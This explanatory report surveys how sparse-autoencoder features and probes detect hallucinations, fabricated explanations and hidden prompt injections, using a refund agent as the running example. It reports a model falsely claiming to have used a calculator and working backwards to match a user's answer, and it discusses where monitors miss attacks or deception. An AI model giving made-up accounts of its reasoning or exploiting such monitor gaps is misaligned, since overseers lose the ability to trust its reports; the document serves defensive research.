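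In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in the words it produces detected hallucinations better than probes did on every model with more than 410 million parameters, and the gap reached 0.157 on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. However, probes can run before the model writes anything. Steering along the probes' directions did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models, so a direction that predicts an error does not necessarily control it.

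### Answers that the documents do not support

The invented delivery date is a narrower problem, because the agent should take the date from the documents it receives. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGLens, a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents provided. RAGLens takes each feature's maximum over the tokens of the answer and keeps the 1,000 features that carry the most information about whether an answer is labeled unsupported. For each of these features, it learns a curve that converts the feature's value into evidence that the answer is or isn't supported, and it adds up the evidence.

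The researchers tested RAGLens on two datasets in which people had labelled the answers of Llama 2 models. RAGTruth contains news summaries, answers to everyday questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Dolly contains answers to instructions that come with an accurate document. The table compares the AUROC of RAGLens with that of the best other method.

| Model | Dataset | RAGLens | Best other method |
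|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.86 | 0.84 |

In three of the four rows, the best other method was ReDeEP, which measures how much the model uses the documents and how much it uses its own memory. The other methods include using probes on raw activations and prompting a model to judge the answer.

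Some of the features are close to what the refund company needs. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires when the model is about to give a number or date that the documents do not contain, for example on the word "of" in "at the age of". When researchers set this feature to zero, the model invented an age of 25, and when they increased it, the model wrote "of an unspecified age". The feature may therefore represent that the information is missing, which the model often ignores. These individual examples do not establish how often the feature would catch an invented date.

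Readable alerts also helped the model correct itself. Human annotators judged 32 of 45 original answers unsupported. This number fell to 28 when the model received a warning and rewrote its answers, and to 25 when the warning also pointed to the suspicious words.

RAGTruth is a flawed test, however, because a detector can score almost as well as ReDeEP while ignoring the content of the answer. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions were unsupported, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. They tried a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with ReDeEP's 0.75.

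They then compared linear probes with SAE probes on each task separately, using activations from the same model. The last row gives the results for probes trained on RAGTruth and applied to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The figures are AUROCs.

| Test | Linear probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Business descriptions | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.62 |
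| All of RAGTruth | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD, after training on RAGTruth | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The SAE probe had no consistent advantage, and neither probe worked on the new dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues did not test RAGLens, which was published later and did better on the same model. When Xiong and colleagues trained and tested RAGLens within a single RAGTruth task, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88, so the type of task cannot explain all of its performance.

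A detector could still do fairly well on these single-task tests through another shortcut, recognising each model's writing style. The tests appear to include answers from several language models, which made things up at very different rates. In the question task, about 4% of GPT-4's answers were unsupported, compared with 52% of Llama 2 7B's.

RAGLens also had mixed results on datasets it was not trained on. A version trained on RAGTruth scored an AUROC of 0.80 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, but a version trained on AggreFact scored 0.53 on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of tasks in RAGTruth.

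The detector worked better when it used each feature's value before the function σ sets most values to zero. A feature could therefore affect the verdict without firing, which is hard to show in an alert. Raw activations did about as well as SAE features when the detector could use many of them, and did worse only when it was limited to a few. This supports using SAE features more for short, readable explanations than for accuracy.

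### Tracing the reasons behind one answer

When the agent's stated reason is true, checking the documents doesn't show whether the agent acted on it. If the item was damaged, the documents support the explanation even if the damage didn't affect the decision. To tell whether it did, a detector would need evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found such evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE rebuilds an activation from a few features, whereas a transcoder uses a few features to predict what part of the model will compute from that activation. This lets researchers trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

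In one case, the model had to find five times the cosine of 23423, rounded down. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a value for the cosine. The trace contained no sign of a calculation, so the model seemed to have guessed.

In another version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace ran from the 4 in the user's hint and the 5 in the problem to the 0.8. The model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a value that would produce the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.76, and the right answer is 3. When the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute, the trace matched the calculation the model had written down.

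The trace of backwards reasoning is better evidence that the model made up its reasoning than the failure to find a calculation, because Lindsey and colleagues could see where the number came from. They caution that a real calculation could be hidden in the part of the model's computation that transcoders leave unexplained.

This shows that a made-up reason can leave a trace, but the researchers did not build a detector. They chose the prompts and analysed each one separately. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Like OpenAI's attribution method, theirs starts with an answer that someone has decided to investigate. A monitor would have to recognise the same pattern automatically in thousands of answers, and a few case studies are not enough to estimate its detection rate or false alarm rate.

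### Do any features represent reasoning?

A detector that takes less effort might use a feature that fires when the model is reasoning. If the feature did not fire while the agent explained its decision, a reviewer could suspect that the explanation had no reasoning behind it. Several research groups have reported such features, usually by finding those that fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But these solutions also contain words like "wait" and "therefore", and a feature may respond only to those words.

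In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish features that respond to reasoning from those that respond to its typical phrases. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It also must not fire in response to typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and must keep firing when the reasoning is reworded.

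Ma and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might miss reasoning and learn the phrases that accompany it instead. Suppose a cue such as "wait" adds 1 to the activation in a single direction, while the reasoning varies from text to text, adding 0.1 in some texts and subtracting 0.1 in others in each of 100 directions. The reasoning is as strong overall as the cue, because its 100 parts have a combined length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the directions are at right angles, minimising the SAE's loss with a sparsity weight λ shrinks the size of every value by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a value of 0.8 and all 100 parts of the reasoning disappear. Ma and colleagues keep the model deliberately simple and offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

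The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The six models were Gemma 3 12B and 4B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes of Gemma 2. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard maths problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and the other texts came from a large general collection. For each combination, the researchers ranked features by how far their average values differed between the two kinds of text:

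d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features and inserted a few of the words or phrases that activated each one most strongly into ordinary text. They then recalculated d, comparing the ordinary text with and without the insertions. If a feature's average value rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.25, d is 0.8. They counted that as a large effect and a d between 0.2 and 0.5 as a small one.

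Between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly, depending on the combination. The detailed results for the two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model cover 1,400 candidates, counting a feature once for each combination in which it came up. About 74% of them responded, and 44% showed a large effect.

The features that did not respond might still have represented reasoning, so the researchers examined up to 20 of them per combination. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, looked at the texts that activated a feature and guessed what it detects. It then tried to prove that the feature was not about reasoning, in up to ten rounds:

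1. It wrote texts without reasoning that fitted its guess. A text counted as a counterexample if the feature's value was more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
2. It rewrote reasoning texts that had activated the feature, keeping their meaning. A new version counted if the feature's value fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini found counterexamples of both kinds for each feature and classified none of the 248 as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many of the features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

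These strict tests may make features look worse than they are. The researchers classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting words, which increases the number that fail. A few counterexamples from a determined search do not show how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary text. Gemini produced the counterexamples and also gave the verdict. Because nobody has a feature known to represent reasoning, the researchers could not check whether such a feature would pass.

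Steering adds little evidence about whether these features take part in reasoning. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B and describe the result as minimal changes or lower accuracy. Two of the features caused large drops on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6% with one and to 20.2% with the other. But strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so accuracy could fall even if the features play no part in reasoning.

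These results concern single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could still be spread over many features, and a classifier might be able to combine it. In their simple model, a linear probe could not do this, because the 100 small parts are positive in some texts and negative in others, so any weighted sum of them averages to zero. A nonlinear classifier that added up their squares could still detect them in the raw activations.

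Even a feature that met all their conditions for a genuine reasoning feature would not expose a made-up reason. An agent might approve a refund because the customer's email was polite, then write, "The item arrived damaged, and the customer asked within 30 days, so the refund is due." That explanation is sound reasoning, so the feature should fire on it even though it isn't why the agent approved the refund.

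### Correct steps can be unused

Other researchers have tried to judge the individual steps of an explanation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE that produces one set of features for a whole step instead of one for each token. A small language model encodes the step and everything before it, and compresses the result into a few active features. A second model rebuilds the text of the step from these features and the earlier text, so the features only need to hold what the step adds.

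Classifiers trained on these features predicted whether a step was correct. The table shows their accuracy on two sets of maths problems, with encoders that started from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary SAE, best version | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
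| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level SAE did better than an ordinary SAE on the easier problems but slightly worse on the harder ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the encoder has access to the finished step, so its output is more like an assessment of the written text than a record of the model's internal state before writing.

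A more important problem for detecting fabricated decisions is that a correct step may have had no effect on the answer. In Anthropic's example of backwards reasoning, "five times 0.8 is 4" is correct arithmetic, but the model had chosen 0.8 to reach the user's answer. A detector of correct steps would pass this fabricated reason. It would also flag some honest reasons. If the refund agent misreads the purchase date and approves a late request for that reason, the detector would flag the step as wrong even though it is an honest account of the decision.

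### A test with planted causes

To measure how well a detector catches made-up reasons, researchers need cases where they know what caused the answer. They can plant the cause themselves, for example by adding a hint to a maths problem or training a refund agent to favour polite emails, and then check in each case whether it changed the answer.

Suppose the agent reads the same email in 20 runs, approves a refund in 18 of them, and always cites the damage as its reason. It still approves 17 of 20 when the researchers remove the mention of damage, but only 3 of 20 when they remove the polite phrases instead. Politeness drove the decision, so they can label the explanation as made up. With another email, removing the mention of damage might cut approvals to 2 of 20 while removing the polite phrases changes nothing, in which case the same explanation would be accurate.

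Some decisions have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a customer politely reports damage, and the agent would approve the refund for either the politeness or the damage alone. Removing one leaves the decision unchanged, so the researchers would have to remove both to see that the decision depends on them. They should count these cases separately, because the damage would have been enough to justify the refund.

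The two groups also have to look alike. If polite phrases appeared only in the cases with made-up reasons, a detector could succeed by recognising politeness. Every email should therefore contain both the polite phrases and the damage, and the agent should explain its decisions in similar words, so that the groups differ mainly in whether the phrases or the damage affected the decision. The final test should use kinds of hidden cause absent from the training data and compare SAE features with a linear probe and with a language model given only the text. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such a test.

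Planted causes may be easier to detect than natural ones, just as Karvonen and colleagues suspected that behaviours trained into a model are easier to detect than natural behaviours. The test should therefore also include ordinary decisions by an agent without special training, with their causes established the same way, by editing the emails and rerunning the agent.

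## What it means when no feature fires

If the refund company monitors a feature labelled "instructions to an AI" and it does not fire on a customer's email, the email may contain no hidden instruction, or it may contain one that the feature failed to detect. In the Secret Hitler game, for example, the deception features did not fire during most of the lies. Such failures have several causes, and better SAEs can fix only some of them.

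### Concepts without a feature

An SAE may have no feature for something the model knows well. Templeton and colleagues checked for this in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They gave the model a name, took the five strongest features on the name's last token, and had a person judge whether any of those features' labels was specifically about that name. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the SAE with 34 million features.

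The missing concepts tended to be rare ones. The researchers counted how often various chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features that ever fire. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million features ever fired, so a concept needed roughly one mention in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE in which about a billion features fire. A newly invented kind of prompt injection may not appear in the training data at all, so the SAE may have no feature for it.

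Other features may represent the information in combination. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similarly, a new kind of injection might activate features for commands, refunds and system messages. A classifier could learn that combination from examples, but an engineer who searched the feature labels for "prompt injection" would find nothing. Some of the information may also be in the reconstruction error, which no feature represents.

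### Concepts split among several features

A concept can also be spread over several narrower features. The smallest of the three Claude SAEs had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. An alarm on one of those eleven could miss text that activates only the others.

Sometimes narrower features replace a general one entirely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. An engineer can raise an alarm when any of the narrower features fires, but has to find them all first, and each added feature brings its own false alarms.

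### Features with unexpected gaps

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists and works in most cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to fire on words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for that specific word fired instead.

The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S. The feature for "short" contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction, and it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the general "starts with S" feature normally would. Removing the "short" feature had a far larger effect on the model's ability to name the first letter than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing that feature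 no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0), the meaning of "short" is (0, 1), and the activation for the word "short" is (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, both have the value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between them can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.4λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature, and the general "starts with S" feature stops firing on "short".

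This can happen whenever one concept always implies another. Every instruction to approve a refund is an instruction, so an SAE trained on many of them might learn a separate feature for refund instructions, and its general instruction feature might not fire on them. The company's alarm would then catch most injections but miss refund instructions, the kind that matters most to the company.

A quick check could miss such a gap. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a hypothetical feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. An engineer who tested it on 20 random words starting with S would have a 36% chance of finding no failures.

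Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They think their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. None of the public Gemma SAEs had first-letter features that matched a linear probe.

### How often a feature fires on similar text

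A feature's sensitivity is the share of suitable new texts on which it fires. It reflects all of these gaps, whatever their cause. Tian and colleagues measured it on new texts written by a language model. For SAEs with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87, so a feature missed about one suitable text in seven on average.

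An alarm would probably miss more than that, for three reasons:

- The researchers left out features that were too rare to give 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.
- They counted any value above zero as firing, while an alarm usually needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.
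- The language model worked from examples of the feature firing, without its label. In early trials, adding the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. An engineer who chooses a feature by its label may therefore expect it to fire on text that it does not respond to.

Rare features can be much less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features still fire after someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When a text activated a feature that normally fires on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the feature fired on the reworded version only 46.7% of the time. With the same SAEs on a different set of texts, the rate was 58.5% for these rare features, compared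 with 95.6% for features that fire at least half the time.

Many of the failures came from the limit on the number of active features. In one case, an SAE with k = 128 ranked a rare feature 128th on the original sentence. After a rewording that kept the meaning, the feature dropped to 155th and no longer fired. Features closest to the cut-off stopped firing 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A detector that uses feature scores from before the cut-off is applied, as RAGLens does to detect unsupported answers, might recover some of the features that narrowly miss it.

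Tian and colleagues found that allowing more active features raised average sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it improved reconstruction. The results may differ because Tian and colleagues excluded many rare features. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations before applying the SAE, while an alarm for a hidden instruction would normally check every token. Their rare features are still common compared with attacks, and they left out features that fire on less than 0.5% of activations. Neither study therefore measures the kind of feature the refund company would need.

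### The wrong layer or an older model

A good feature can also fail because the SAE covers the wrong part of the model. In the backdoor study described earlier, the best feature for one trigger detected it well at layer 15 but poorly at layer 26, so a company with an SAE only for layer 26 might have concluded there was no trigger.

An SAE may also have been trained on an earlier version of the model. For example, a company may use a public SAE trained on the original model, then fine-tune the model on its own refund cases. Much of the SAE may still work afterwards. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of its features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares an SAE trained on Dream-7B before the model learned to follow instructions with one trained afterwards. On the updated model, the older SAE did about as well as the newer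 one at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

An SAE that performs well on average can still reconstruct an important concept inaccurately. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma SAEs trained on the original model with versions trained further on chat data. Inserting either kind into the chat model had a similar effect on its predictions. However, when reconstructing the direction associated with refusing requests, the original SAEs reached a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, while the updated ones reached 0.98. These figures measure reconstruction and do not show how many attacks an outdated SAE would miss.

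The company can test for this by running the same attacks through the model before and after each update and comparing how often the chosen features fire. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses an unchanged SAE in a similar way, to identify which features fine-tuning disrupts. But an old SAE may not have a feature for something the model has newly learned, so the company should also test attacks related to the new training.

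### What larger and newer SAEs improve

Larger dictionaries help with missing concepts but make several of the other problems worse. Matryoshka SAEs address splitting and absorption more directly. The one that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features and must also reconstruct each activation using only the first 2,048, then the first 6,144, and so on. A general feature in the first group can't rely on a narrower feature outside the group to cover some of its cases, because the narrower feature isn't available for that group's reconstruction.

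The table combines their results with those of Templeton, Chanin, Tian and their colleagues. The Matryoshka figures for splitting and absorption come from first-letter tests with an average of 40 active features per token, and are compared with those for a standard SAE of the same size.

| Problem | Larger dictionary | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No feature for the concept | Better, since rarer concepts have features | No clear evidence |
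| Concept split among features | Worse | Better: one feature per letter instead of three |
| General feature has gaps (absorption) | Worse | Better: absorption rate of 0.05 instead of 0.49 |
| Feature does not fire on similar text | Worse: average sensitivity is 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million | Sensitivity still falls as the dictionary grows |
| Wrong layer or outdated SAE | No help | No help |

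The Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption with little loss of accuracy. It accounted for 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, but took about 50% longer to train. Whether a word starts with S is a much simpler question than whether an email contains a hidden instruction, so the absorption rate for manipulation could be quite different.

Training a new SAE can also change which features are available. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. A company that replaces its SAE therefore has to choose and test its alarm features again.

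Huang and colleagues tried to make features fire more reliably on reworded text by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty applies when a feature fired on the original text but its activation on the reworded version is below the cut-off or too close to it. On GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. On the much larger Gemma 2 9B, it made no real difference (64.7% before and 63.9% after).

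### Deliberate changes to the input

Small changes to an input can switch features on or off while the model's own activations change little, as Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*.

SAEs may be more useful against attackers as part of the model than as monitors. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction while the model was running, so all later layers used the reconstruction. They tested six models against two automated jailbreak methods. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other, even though the attacks could adapt to the modified model.

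The protection was stronger when the SAE used fewer features. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks developed against the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an average of 11 active features and 21.2% of the time with 310. This may be because a sparser reconstruction discards more of the detail that the attacks rely on. If so, losing information makes an SAE a better defence even though it makes it a worse detector. The loss can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, depending on the layer. The experiment did not test whether any feature fires on the attacks, so it gives no further reason to trust an input when no feature fires.

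### How much silence is worth

If a feature misses most manipulated inputs, its firing can still be strong evidence of manipulation, but its failure to fire is only weak evidence that an input is clean. Suppose employees set aside emails that look suspicious, and one in ten of these contains a hidden instruction. A feature fires on 1% of the harmless ones. If its detection rate is 90%, an email has a 91% chance of containing an instruction when the feature fires and a 1.1% chance when it does not. If the detection rate is only 30%, firing still raises the chance from 10% to 77%, but not firing lowers it only to 7.3%.

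The general formula for silence is

chance of an attack = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of emails that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If the feature never fires on anything, d and f are both zero and the result is p, so silence has told the company nothing.

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so almost every email that a detector leaves unflagged will be harmless, even if the detector never fires. Only tests on known attacks can show the company whether the absence of a flag is evidence that an email is harmless.

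Those attacks have to resemble the ones the company expects to face. The SAE probe in Fomin's study caught most of the harmful requests in one collection but missed most of those in another, so anyone who applied the first collection's detection rate to the second would have been far too reassured when the probe did not fire. The number of tests also matters, because a feature that fires on all of 30 test injections could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90% on injections of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company has no value of d to put into the formula for a kind of attack it has never tested, so it should not treat an email as safer from that kind of attack because no feature fired.
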